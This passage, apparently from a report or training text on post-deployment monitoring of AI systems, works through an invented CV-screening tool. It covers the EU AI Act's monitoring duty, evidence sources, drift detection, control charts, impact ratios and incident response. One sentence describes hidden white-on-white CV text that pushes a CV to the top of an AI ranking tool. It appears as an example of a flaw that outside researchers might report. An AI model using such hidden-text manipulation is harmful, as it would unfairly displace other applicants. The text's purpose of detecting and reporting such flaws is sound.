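A small number of applicants is a reason to wait longer. Suppose 15 men and 15 women apply to an employer for one vacancy in a month, and six men and four women reach the top ten. The impact ratio for women is 0.67, but one more woman in place of a man would have made it 1. The provider can combine data from several months or employers, although a combined figure can hide a serious problem at one employer.

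### What Article 72 of the AI Act requires

Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU, including recruitment tools, must by law have a monitoring plan. Under Article 72, they must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and the data must be good enough to show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, so an inbox for complaints would probably not be enough. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as a chatbot that applicants use to write their CVs.

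The data may come from deployers or other sources, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement agencies. The monitoring system must follow a written plan that is part of the AI system's technical documentation. Article 72 does not set thresholds or an interval between checks.

The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan, with a list of what the plan had to include, by 2 February 2026. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, removed this requirement. The Commission now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. According to a recital to the Omnibus, the change will give providers more flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. But it will also make it harder for regulators and customers to compare providers' plans.

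According to the law firm Cobalt, the postponed requirements for high-risk systems apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027, so a provider that waits for the template may have only three months to build its monitoring. It is less clear when Article 72 itself starts to apply, because the Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 72 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* dates the monitoring duty from 2 August 2026 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law. The provider of a recruitment tool should have its plan ready by December 2027 at the latest.

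Tools on the market by the deadline can stay exempt from the new rules as long as their design does not change significantly. The provider therefore needs to record every update, if only to show that none ended the exemption.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it catches | What it misses | How it is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Errors, delays and changes in how people use the system | Harm outside the software, and whether an output was right | Towards what engineers chose to record |
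| Sampled human review | Wrong or unfair outputs that take judgement to recognise | Rare faults, unless the sample is large | Towards the reviewers' own opinions |
| Automated review by another model | Faults that someone can describe in advance, across every use | Faults missing from its instructions | Errors that both models make look correct |
| Complaints | Harm as people experience it, including surprises | People who do not know that AI was involved or that they can complain | Towards people who are angry or confident |
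| Structured audits by users | Harms that people recognise from their own lives | Faults that show only in the company's own data | Towards what the recruited users know about |
| Outside researchers' flaw reports | Weaknesses that others can reproduce | How often the weakness matters in ordinary use | Towards systems that researchers can get access to |
| Public incident databases | Harms at other companies | Anything nobody made public, and how much people use each system | Towards events that make the news |

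No single source is enough. A log can show that a recruiter opened a CV for four seconds, but not that the recruiter was tired or trusted the ranking. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* advises organisations to combine logs with what they learn from talking to experts in the field and people the system may affect, and to study in depth some of the cases that automated tools flag.

Human reviewers can't keep up with a system in heavy use, so providers often have another model check the outputs first. People then need to examine some of the outputs that the reviewing model did not flag, because the flagged ones won't show what it missed. In the invented example, the reviewing model flags 400 of the day's 20,000 rankings. Staff check 50 of the flagged rankings and 50 of the other 19,600. If they find one bad ranking among the 50 unflagged ones, the model may be missing around 390 bad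 rankings a day. One case is far too few for a firm estimate, but it is a good reason to check several hundred more unflagged rankings.

Outside researchers can report a *flaw*, a condition in a system that leads to undesirable effects, before it has harmed anyone, but they may struggle to find someone to tell. Rao and colleagues cite work that found no central body for receiving such reports, and one participant in their workshops did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security vulnerability. For example, a researcher might discover that adding white text on a white background moves a CV to the top of a CV-ranking tool's results. The same trick may work on every rival tool built on the same model, so the researcher would have to contact each company separately.

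Incident databases are useful for ideas about what could go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it does, because each database applies its own criteria and, as one participant put it, incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". Some harms also involve no dramatic event for a journalist to report. If the CV-screening tool slightly underrates thousands of people, each of them sees only one ordinary rejection.

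### Audits by users

Users sometimes notice harms that experts miss because those harms affect their own lives. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and noticed that the images tended to show disabled people in wheelchairs, sad and alone. Such observations are hard to turn into reports that engineers can use, and Deng and colleagues designed a tool, also called WeAudit, to help.

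They began with 11 people aged 18 to 80, ten of whom had never used an AI image generator. Each spent 20 to 30 minutes looking for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, and thinking aloud as they worked. The participants then continued for another 20 minutes with three rough prototypes: a side-by-side view of two sets of images, an example of a user's report, and a list of types of harm. The researchers also interviewed seven industry practitioners who had already involved users in testing.

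One participant asked for "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in the objects that appeared with people, and repeated the request with "in the U.S." and "in Africa" added. All 11 participants found the side-by-side view helpful for this kind of comparison. Participants found more when they tested subjects they knew, such as places where they had lived or their own hobbies. But almost none thought to do this until the researchers suggested it, so a company that simply invites users to look for problems will probably miss much of what its users know.

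WeAudit lets users compare images, learn from one another's findings, write structured reports, and discuss and verify each other's reports. In the main study, 45 users spent three weeks auditing Stable Diffusion with it. Deng and colleagues then showed the reports to ten industry practitioners. The researchers conclude that the tool helped users notice biases they might have overlooked, made their audits broader and deeper, and produced reports that practitioners found they could act on.

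The practitioners said they could imagine using WeAudit in their own work, which is weaker evidence than a record of faults found and repaired. At least three of the ten had taken part in the interviews that shaped the design, so they may have been inclined to like the result. The study makes a good case for giving users structure and examples, but no one yet knows how much harm such audits prevent.

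Applying the method to the invented CV-screening tool would take some preparation, because applicants never see the rankings. The provider could give volunteers a test version and let them submit pairs of CVs that differ in one detail. Someone who had left work for two years to care for a parent might try the same CV with and without the gap. The provider's engineers might not have thought to test this if none of them had ever had such a gap.

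### Analysing conversations while protecting privacy

The text people type into an AI system is often the best evidence of what they use it for. It can also contain their health problems, their colleagues' names or their employer's secrets, so some providers analyse conversations in bulk to let staff see patterns without reading individual messages.

In Anthropic's tool Clio, a well-known example, a model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Analysts see the description and size of each group, except for groups with too few people. The method can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, because the groups come from the conversations instead of a list written in advance.

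Clio's developers, whom Rao and colleagues cite, describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Suppose the provider of the CV-screening tool analyses recruiters' typed instructions in this way and displays only groups of 50 or more instructions. A group of 30 from one retailer about ranking its existing staff for redundancy will not appear. If the provider lowers the minimum to ten, the group will appear, but its description may reveal which retailer it is and perhaps which employees are at risk.

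Even after names are removed, the time of a message and a few details of what someone did can be enough to identify them. Automated detectors of personal information also miss a lot. In one collection of chatbot conversations, they mostly failed to detect the sensitive material in sexually explicit stories.

Bulk analysis also cannot establish what a user intended or what happened after the conversation ended. For example, an instruction to rank staff for redundancy looks the same whether the manager followed the ranking or ignored it. Patterns in one company's system also may not hold for another's.

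A provider can ease the trade-off by separating routine analysis from investigation. Most staff would see only the large groups. When a signal crosses a threshold, a few named people could open original messages, within the limits of data protection law, and the system would record each access. This protects users less than a complete ban on reading messages, but a ban might leave the provider unable to confirm a serious problem.

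### Why evidence fails to arrive

Receiving few complaints may mean that the system works well, or that nobody can find the complaints channel. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that people will not report problems if reporting is too much trouble or if they do not know they can. In the invented example, the complaints form is on the provider's website, but applicants deal only with the employer and have never heard of the provider. The link to the form should be in the message that tells applicants the outcome of their application. The provider should also submit trial complaints and count how many reach the right staff, because complaints can go astray after people make them, as they did in New York City.

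A participant in the workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose the provider surveys 1,000 recruiters and 40 reply, of whom 30 are dissatisfied. That is 75% of the replies, but the share of all 1,000 who are dissatisfied could be anywhere from 3% to 99%, because 960 did not reply. The provider would learn more by calling 50 of those 960, chosen at random, than by sending the survey to another 1,000 recruiters.

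The evidence is often split between the provider and the deployer. In the example, the provider sees rankings from all 400 employers but does not know who got the jobs. Each employer knows whom it interviewed and hired but cannot see other employers' results, and may not know that the model has changed. If an update made the tool worse at ranking nurses, the provider would not notice, and a hospital would see only a few disappointing interviews.

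The law closes only part of this gap. Deployers of high-risk systems have to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and tell the provider about serious incidents, but a few disappointing interviews don't count as one. Logs can contain personal data that a company isn't legally allowed to share without consent, and providers may have promised their business customers confidentiality. Both sides also have little incentive to volunteer bad news.

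The provider and the employer can specify in their contract what information to exchange. Counts will often be enough. Each month the employer could report how many applicants from each part of the ranking it interviewed and hired, broken down by sex, and the provider could give the date and purpose of every update. Very small employers would have to combine several months of counts, since a count of one hire can identify a person.

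### Looking for risks that nobody listed

A plan built from assumptions can only test the ones someone wrote down. Even the companies that build the most advanced models have promised little beyond such tests. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

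Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and included no process for detecting new threats. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many set thresholds using words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

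These scores cover what companies promised in writing, and some companies may do more in practice. The scores also combine the search for new risks before release with the search afterwards. But if a company has not committed to looking for new risks, outsiders cannot hold it to doing so, and it can easily drop the work when a launch is late.

An assessor can set aside time for this search. In the invented example, someone at the provider spends a day each month reading complaints that fit no category and looking through the groups of typed instructions, only to find anything the original assessment did not predict. In the third month, a large new group appears. Recruiters at dozens of employers have started typing "put people who live nearby first", which none of the five rows in the plan covers. In a city where ethnic groups live in different districts, this harmless-sounding instruction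 could shut some of them out of jobs. The assessor adds a sixth row to the plan, with the impact ratio by ethnic group as its signal.

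## Detecting a change and re-estimating the risk

Most measurements differ a little from one month to the next even when nothing is wrong. The assessor has to tell these chance differences from real changes, and then work out how the real changes affect the risk. Ordinary statistics are enough for much of this work, although Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the field's unsolved difficulties.

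### Choosing a baseline

A *baseline* is the set of earlier measurements with which the assessor compares new ones. The first few months of use often make a better baseline than test results from before release, because the tests may not have resembled real use, in which case even the first week of use will look like a change. But someone needs to have checked that the system was working properly in those months, since otherwise a fault that was present from the start will look normal.

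In the invented example, recruiters agreed with the CV-screening tool's rankings 88% of the time before release. With 200 applicants in each monthly check, chance alone will usually put the figure between 83% and 93% if nothing changes, so a result of 85% is no reason to act. Chance alone would push the figure below the plan's threshold of 80% in fewer than one month in 1,000. But the threshold isn't very sensitive. If agreement really fell to 80%, about half of the monthly samples would still come out at 80% or higher.

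The baseline should also stay fixed until someone has a good reason to move it. If an assessor compares each month only with the month before, agreement could fall by one point a month for a year without any single drop looking alarming.

Results can change because the measurement has changed, even if the system hasn't. If agreement drops to 78%, the tool may be ranking applicants worse, or two unusually strict recruiters may have joined the panel. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses the same problem when a second model judges the outputs of a medical AI system. Having the judge rescore a fixed set of reference cases can reveal a change in the judge. Fixed cases can't show whether the judge is still reliable on today's patients, so clinicians should review fresh cases too. In the example, the provider could mix 50 applicants from the original test into each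 month's 200. If the recruiters' verdicts on those 50 have shifted, the panel has changed.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in what they mean

Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in the data.

| Kind of change | What changes | Invented example: the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, while the right answer for any given input stays the same | More school-leavers apply, but a given CV deserves the same ranking as before |
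| Label shift | How common each right answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same | A rival employer closes, and a larger share of applicants are well qualified |
| Concept drift | The right answer for a given input | Applicants copy the wording of job advertisements, so matching wording no longer indicates experience |

An assessor can look for changed inputs on the day they arrive, because this doesn't require knowing the right answers. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text, sets out four steps. The assessor picks two periods to compare, summarises the data from each, measures how far apart the summaries are, and checks whether chance could explain the distance. Suppose the provider compares the length of CVs in March and September. For the last step, it can pool all the CVs, split them at random into two groups, measure the distance between the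 groups, and repeat this 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits produce a distance as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

A real change in the inputs does not always affect performance, as the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out. Longer CVs, for instance, may be just as easy to rank. Dolin and colleagues therefore test separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance. If performance has fallen, the assessor looks for the groups affected, since an average can hide them. An assessor who tested only the inputs could miss concept drift, because the CVs might look the same while their meaning changed.

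### A decline that accuracy did not show

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate how likely each of its more than five million primary-care patients is to enter hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied how the algorithm's performance changed over time. They applied the original formula to patients' records each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked which patients had entered hospital or died by the following March. This gave them 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans. In the main analysis, they treated the 10% of patients with the highest scores as flagged.

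The share of flagged patients who went on to enter hospital or die fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, and the researchers estimated that the drift had added 18,288 false alarms. Yet the algorithm's overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years. Accuracy is measured across all patients, and the great majority neither enter hospital nor die, so the many patients it rightly left unflagged hid the change among the flagged ones. An algorithm that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate in the final year.

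The researchers found no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic. Afterwards, the share of all patients who entered hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and 19 of the algorithm's inputs had shifted markedly, including hospital stays and telehealth use. The researchers rebuilt the algorithm without the inputs they suspected of causing the drift, but the drift was no smaller.

The lower outcome rate explains most of the decline. In both years the algorithm flagged about 48% of the patients who later entered hospital or died. Because it always flags a tenth of patients, more of its flags are false alarms in a year with fewer bad outcomes, even if it ranks patients equally well. Some of the patients counted as false alarms may also have been sick but stayed away from hospital during the pandemic.

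The drift also affected a figure that managers used to track palliative care, which eases the symptoms of serious illness. The share of flagged patients who received a palliative care visit barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. A manager who watched only that figure would have missed the rise in false alarms among the patients visited, from 61% to 69%.

For the CV-screening tool, the equivalent of accuracy would be the share of all applicants the tool places correctly. If most applicants are plainly unsuitable, that share could stay high even if the tool gave low rankings to half of the suitable ones. The assessor should measure the errors that cause the harm, which here are low rankings for suitable applicants.

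### Control charts

A *control chart* plots a measurement over time, with an upper and a lower limit. The limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below the baseline average, where a standard deviation is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For many measurements, only about one reading in 370 will fall outside the limits by chance.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses such charts to watch 17 algorithms it built for medical images. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Even the simplest measure, how often each algorithm ran per week, showed that two had stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the label on a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change in the hospital's computer systems had cut the algorithm off. Staff already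 had an alternative, and the clinic retired the disconnected algorithm.

Another chart showed a sudden peak in the number of times radiologists accepted or rejected one algorithm's results. The peak came from a new user who had been clicking on the wrong results, not from a fault in the algorithm, so the team improved its training materials.

Some failures showed a pattern only when the team reviewed many cases together. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing, and each crash looked unique to the staff who reported it. In its 2024 annual review, the team traced many of the crashes to a new type of scanner, and then to the very large images and thin slices that it often produced. Specialists needed a median of 19 minutes per case with a working outline and 44 without one. Cook and colleagues describe their own programme and do not count false alarms or missed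 problems, so their account shows what monitoring can find but not how reliably.

An ordinary control chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes. In the invented example, the provider checks 300 CVs a week for wording copied from the job advertisement. The baseline is 10%, which puts the chart's limits at about 5% and 15%. If the true share rises to 13%, the weekly figure will cross the upper limit in only about one week in eight. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, detects the change sooner because it adds up the weekly deviations from the baseline. Six weeks at 13% add up to 18 percentage points above the baseline, whereas chance would typically move a six-week total by about four points in either direction.

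### Forty indicators and two false alarms a week

Suppose the provider tests 40 independent indicators every week at the 5% level, so that each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The provider will get an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms a week, or about 100 a year, and 87% of weeks will have at least one. Staff who investigate two false alarms every week will soon stop taking alarms seriously. Real indicators are seldom independent, since a busy month can move several together. The average would still be two a week, but the false alarms would come in clusters, which look more convincing than isolated ones.

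The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each indicator then sets off an alarm only if chance would produce such a result at most one time in 800, and only about 5% of weeks will contain a false alarm. However, the provider will miss more of the real changes, or find them later. Another option is to act only when the same indicator sets off an alarm two weeks running. If the weeks are independent, false alarms fall to about one in ten weeks, but the provider responds to real changes a week later. That delay would be acceptable for a change in the length of CVs, but not for an error that can lose someone a job.

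The choice of test also matters. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with five common methods, using a public data set on about 30,000 adults and their incomes. Each day's batch came from the same data as the baseline, so every alarm was false. One popular method, the population stability index, sorts people into ten bins and measures how much the share in each bin has changed. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 people a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two days with 200. In a batch of 50, each bin holds about five people, and chance can easily make that three or eight.

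Singh also added real drift by gradually raising people's ages by up to 20 years. Maximum mean discrepancy, which had raised almost no false alarms, missed nearly all of this drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the point where two distributions differ most, did best. It raised false alarms on less than one day in 30 and detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of the days when they were present. But Singh changed only one variable in one data set, which suits a test that examines variables one at a time. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, yet the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without it, so the case for the correction has to rest on the arithmetic.

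Before switching on an alarm, an assessor can do a similar check by running the alarm on data from several months when nothing went wrong and counting how often it goes off.

### When correct answers arrive late or never

The most direct way to detect a decline in a system's performance is to compare its outputs with the correct answers. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that the need for correct answers limits the method's use in real time and makes it better suited to periodic audits. In recruitment, for example, an employer may wait a year to learn whether a new employee is good at the job, and it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

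Waiting therefore doesn't solve the problem. If the hypothetical tool starts ranking good nurses too low, the nurses the hospital hires may still perform well, and the tool will then appear to work. To detect the fault, the hospital would need to know how the nurses it didn't hire would have performed, and it has no record of that.

The remedy is to find out the correct answer for a random sample of cases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI has reported as normal without a radiologist seeing them. Incident reports alone are not enough, it argues, because staff report too few problems with medical devices. An employer could likewise interview a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants each month. If several are strong candidates, the employer should investigate the ranking.

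Between samples, the assessor can watch for indirect signs of a change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025) adapts control-chart methods to periodic monitoring where correct answers are not immediately available. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* uses a group of other models to check software that detects bleeding in the brain.

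In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried several indirect signs together. To simulate monitoring in use, they ran stored chest X-rays from two UK hospital groups through two commercial AI products. They estimated how often each product should report each abnormality it covered, given the patients' ages and sexes, and used CUSUM charts to look for a doubling or halving of the odds of a report. They set each chart's alarm limits by simulating 5,000 histories without any change, so that its chance of a false alarm was about 5%.

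On 898 X-rays from the first site, all but four charts stayed within their limits. One of the four suggested that a product had begun to report too many masses in the middle of the chest. The team did not correct for running many charts at once, and it acknowledges that some of the signals may have been due to chance. It had no such results for the second site because the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days and nobody had extracted them in time.

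Luis and colleagues also asked four readers at each site to accept or reject the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. The acceptance rate stayed level at the first site and rose at the second, from about 70% to just over 80% by the researchers' model. The readers may have been learning when to trust the product, or they may have stopped checking it properly. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no correct answers to compare the readers' decisions with. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the platform, and the study did not test whether any alarm would have helped a patient. The study shows that hospitals can collect such signals, and that someone then has to look at actual cases to find out what they mean.

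### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A system can become less fair without becoming less accurate on average, so the assessor needs a separate measure of fairness. The monitoring plan uses the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces the law against workplace discrimination, sets out the rule in guidelines from 1978. According to National Law Review, the agency was preparing to withdraw those guidelines in late 2026.

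The guidelines allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold. If a smaller difference is significant both statistically and in practice, it can still count as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that a selection method disadvantages one group. A larger difference may not count if it comes from small numbers and could be due to chance.

In the invented example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to one large employer each month, and selection means an invitation to interview. At first the employer invites 27% of the women and 30% of the men, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. Some months later it still invites 30% of the men but only 22.8% of the women, and the ratio is 0.76. Real employers often lack the data on sex or ethnicity that this calculation needs.

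To see how much of this could be chance, the assessor calculates a 95% interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. With 228 women and 300 men invited, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/228 − 1/1,000 + 1/300 − 1/1,000), or about 0.076. Dividing and multiplying 0.76 by e^(1.96 × 0.076), which is about 1.16, gives an interval from 0.66 to 0.88.

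| Applicants in the month | Impact ratio | 95% interval | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 women and 1,000 men, at first | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.03 | The data do not establish a difference between women and men |
| 1,000 women and 1,000 men, later | 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.88 | Women had a lower selection rate, and chance is a poor explanation |
| 100 women and 100 men, at the later rates | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.21 | The data fit a serious disadvantage for women, and also none |

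The later result crosses the plan's threshold of 0.85, so the assessor has to investigate. The true ratio may still be four-fifths or higher, because the interval includes values on both sides of 0.8. It is also possible that the ratio has not fallen. The later ratio is 0.84 times the earlier one, but the 95% interval for that comparison runs from 0.69 to 1.03, which just includes 1, or no change. With six months of data at the earlier rates, the interval would run from 0.72 to 0.99, and chance would be a less likely explanation for the fall.

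With 100 women and 100 men, the assessor can't tell whether the tool is fair. Even if both groups had a true selection rate of 30%, the women's ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in about 15% of months. The EEOC's guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at the same method's results in similar circumstances elsewhere. Ten months of data at these rates, or one month from each of ten similar employers, would bring the interval back to 0.66–0.88.

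A statistically clear difference may still have a cause other than the tool. Suppose that in the later month 750 of the men and 300 of the women apply for warehouse jobs, where the employer invites 34% of each. The other 250 men and 700 women apply for office jobs, where it invites 18% of each. Overall it invites 300 men and 228 women, the same figures that gave the ratio of 0.76, although men and women have the same chance of an invitation within each kind of job. The assessor should therefore calculate the ratio for each kind of job before attributing the difference to the ranking.

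If the difference remains, the next step is to look at each stage of selection, as the guidelines call for when the whole process shows an adverse impact. If women and men are equally likely to reach the top ten for a vacancy but recruiters invite fewer of the women, repairing the model won't help.

### Re-estimating a rare, serious error

Ratios and control charts need plenty of data, but assessors must also estimate the rate of serious errors that may happen only a few times a year. Suppose the invented tool sometimes confuses two applicants with the same name and attaches one person's criminal conviction to the other's record. An older product made this error about once in 100,000 applications. The provider can use that rate as a *prior*, an estimate made before the new evidence arrives, and give it the same weight as observing one error in 100,000 applications.

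Employers then report six such errors in 200,000 applications, the number they process together in ten days. At the old rate, the provider would expect two errors, and six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

The assessor can combine the old evidence with the new using two standard distributions. A *Poisson distribution* describes how many events to expect when events are rare and independent of each other. A *gamma distribution* describes which underlying rates are plausible, and how plausible each is. Used together, they reduce the calculation to addition and one division. The assessor adds the six new events to the one in the prior, adds the 200,000 new applications to the prior's 100,000, and divides 7 by 300,000. The new estimate is 2.3 per 100,000, with a 95% range from 0.9 to 4.4.

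This calculation assumes that somebody reports every error. If people report only one in three, 200,000 applications yield only as many reports as about 67,000 would with full reporting. The estimate becomes 7 divided by about 167,000, or 4.2 per 100,000, with a range from 1.7 to 7.8. It doesn't triple, because part of it still comes from the older product. Multiplying the six reports by three and entering 18 events would be a mistake, because it would count 12 guessed events as if someone had observed them.

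To check the reporting rate, the provider could search its records for applicants who share a name, look for mixed-up convictions, and count how many of those cases had already led to a report. It should also check that the six errors were independent. If they all came from one employer on the afternoon of a faulty update, the calculation is wrong to assume a steady rate.

### Severity, exposure and harms nobody reports

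At 20,000 applications a day, 2.3 errors per 100,000 would mean about 170 a year, and 4.2 would mean about 300. The severity depends on what happens to the people affected. The provider may have assumed that a recruiter would notice the false conviction and ask about it, and the six known cases can test that assumption. If four of the applicants were rejected without any question, the harm is more severe than first estimated, and the risk has risen in both frequency and severity. Serious cases are more likely to be reported, so the assessor shouldn't assume that the unreported errors had the same consequences.

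An average rate can hide who bears the risk. If the error affects only people who share a full name with another applicant, and they make up a tenth of all applicants, their rate is ten times the average. Many more people would share a full name in a community where a few surnames are very common. Someone who sends 30 applications to employers that use the tool also runs about 30 times the risk of someone who sends one, and the people who have been out of work longest will usually have sent the most.

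The victim of a mixed-up conviction might discover the error, but any women harmed by the fall in the impact ratio may have no way to discover it. At the earlier rate, the employer would have invited 270 women to interview, but it invited 228. If the tool caused the difference, 42 women a month lost an interview, but nobody can say which 42, and no complaint will describe what happened to them. The assessor can find a harm of this kind only by comparing groups, and should record it alongside the errors that people do report.

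### Whether numerical estimates give false precision

A figure such as 2.3 per 100,000 depends on the assessor's choices. One assumption about reporting nearly doubled it. With the same six events, the estimate would have been 1.3 if the provider had given its older product ten times as much weight in the prior, and 3.0 if it had ignored that product. Someone who sees only the final figure in a report to the board will probably trust it too much, because it looks like a measurement.

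Describing the risk as "low" would only hide these assumptions, and two readers could understand the word differently. A number can also be shown to be wrong. If the rate is 2.3 per 100,000 and people report every error, the next 200,000 applications should produce roughly five reports. Fifteen would show that something in the estimate was badly wrong, whereas almost any number of reports is compatible with "low".

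The assessor should give the estimate with its range and main assumptions, and consider whether the uncertainty affects the decision. Suppose the provider has decided to switch off the automatic matching of records if the error rate exceeds 10 per 100,000. The top of every range so far is below that limit, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision. If the limit were 3 per 100,000, the decision would depend on how many errors go unreported, and the provider should find that out before deciding.

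The objection is right about some common uses of numbers. Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, but the scores only show order, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A misspelt name that occurs every day would score 5 × 1 and a false conviction once a year would score 1 × 5, so the two would count as equal risks.

Some harms, such as a new kind of attack on the tool, also have no past cases to count, so a probability for them would be little more than a guess. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, NIST's risk management framework uses qualitative measures and adds quantitative ones where possible. For a new kind of attack, an assessor can describe how it would work, whom it would harm and what evidence would show that it had begun. For the mixed-up convictions, the assessor can write that the tool probably makes between one and eight such errors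 per 100,000 applications, and that the uncertainty comes mainly from not knowing how many applicants ever find out.

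## Deciding what to do about a finding and whom to tell

Once an assessor re-estimates a risk, someone has to decide what to do about it, often before anyone knows the cause. This usually takes seven steps: preserving the evidence, judging the urgency, finding the cause, choosing a response, notifying those who need to know, checking that the response worked, and revising the risk assessment. The order can change, since the provider may stop the system before investigating when lives are at risk, and the law may require it to notify an authority before the investigation ends.

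### From the first report to closure

Ordinary operations destroy evidence because logs expire, updates overwrite settings, and a supplier may replace the model that caused the problem. The assessor should therefore start by saving an exact copy of the system as it ran, including the model version, standing instructions and settings, so that investigators can experiment on the copy. The assessor should save the affected inputs and outputs with it, along with a dated note of who reported what.

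Urgency depends on whether the harm is still happening, how many people it will reach each day, and whether anyone can undo it. The assessor does not need to be certain of the cause if a temporary measure takes little work. In the invented example, the employer whose impact ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.76 receives 2,000 applications a month. If the CV-screening tool caused the whole fall, about ten women a week are losing an interview. Recruiters could instead read every CV without seeing the rankings, which would take about 23 hours a week at three minutes per CV. If there is only a 50% chance that the tool caused the fall, this would still save an average of five interviews a week, and the employer can restore the rankings as soon as someone has shown that the tool was not the cause.

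To find the cause, investigators list everything that changed shortly before the problem began. They test the changes one at a time because several may overlap, as they did in Claude Code. They also need to find out why nobody caught the fault earlier. If the provider repairs a faulty update but does not add the test that would have caught it, the next update can fail in the same way.

Someone who did not make the repair should check whether it worked. The assessor can close the case once the measurements have recovered, someone has addressed the harm already done to people, and the risk assessment includes the new estimate and any new signals or triggers. If investigators never find the cause, the record should include this, and closer monitoring should continue.

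### Comparing the responses

| Response | Speed | Side effects | How easily the provider can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | Hours | Any harm continues in the meantime | At once |
| Warning to users | Hours to days | Some users ignore it, and others stop trusting sound results | With difficulty, because a correction may not reach everyone who saw the warning |
| Restricting a use | Hours, if the software already allows it | Users lose a function and may find a riskier way to do the same thing | At once |
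| Reverting to an earlier version | Hours to days | Old faults return, including security flaws | Easily, if the provider kept both versions |
| A fix | Days to months | The fix may introduce new faults | Easily, if the provider kept the previous version |
| Withdrawal | Minutes, if the provider runs the system itself | Everyone loses the benefits, and whatever replaces the system may be worse | Easily in technical terms, but customers may have left |

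Providers often combine a quick response with a slower one, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's instructions before restoring the previous version.

A provider can revert to an earlier version only if it is still available. Many providers build on another company's model, and that company may have retired the version they need. Before installing each update, a provider should make sure that it can revert.

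An organization that withdraws an AI system needs a fallback. Patients still develop sepsis when a hospital pauses its alerts, and an employer that stops using rankings will depend on recruiters who may have biases of their own. The employer should keep calculating the impact ratio while recruiters work without the rankings.

The AI Act defines "withdrawal" more narrowly, as measures that stop a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. It does not include recalling the system from existing customers. A provider could therefore withdraw the CV-screening tool in the legal sense while 400 employers kept using it.

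### Naming the person who can stop the system

Stopping a system costs money immediately, and nobody may ever see the harm that stopping it prevented. An employee who finds a fault late on a Friday and does not know who may stop the system will probably wait until Monday. In that time, a tool that ranks 20,000 CVs a day would rank about 50,000 more.

The people who first notice a problem often have no power to stop the system, while those with the power may be responsible for its revenue. Each organisation should therefore name one person and a deputy who can stop the system without asking anyone, and write down when they must do so. Both need the passwords and a tested shutdown switch. Restarting should require a second person's agreement, because pressure to restart begins as soon as the system is down.

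Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If a company punishes someone for stopping the system over a false alarm, others will hesitate to stop it when there is a real problem.

The employer and the provider each need someone who can stop the use of rankings, the employer in its own organisation and the provider in all 400. The contract should let the employer stop using the rankings without a penalty.

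### Why nobody can recall released weights

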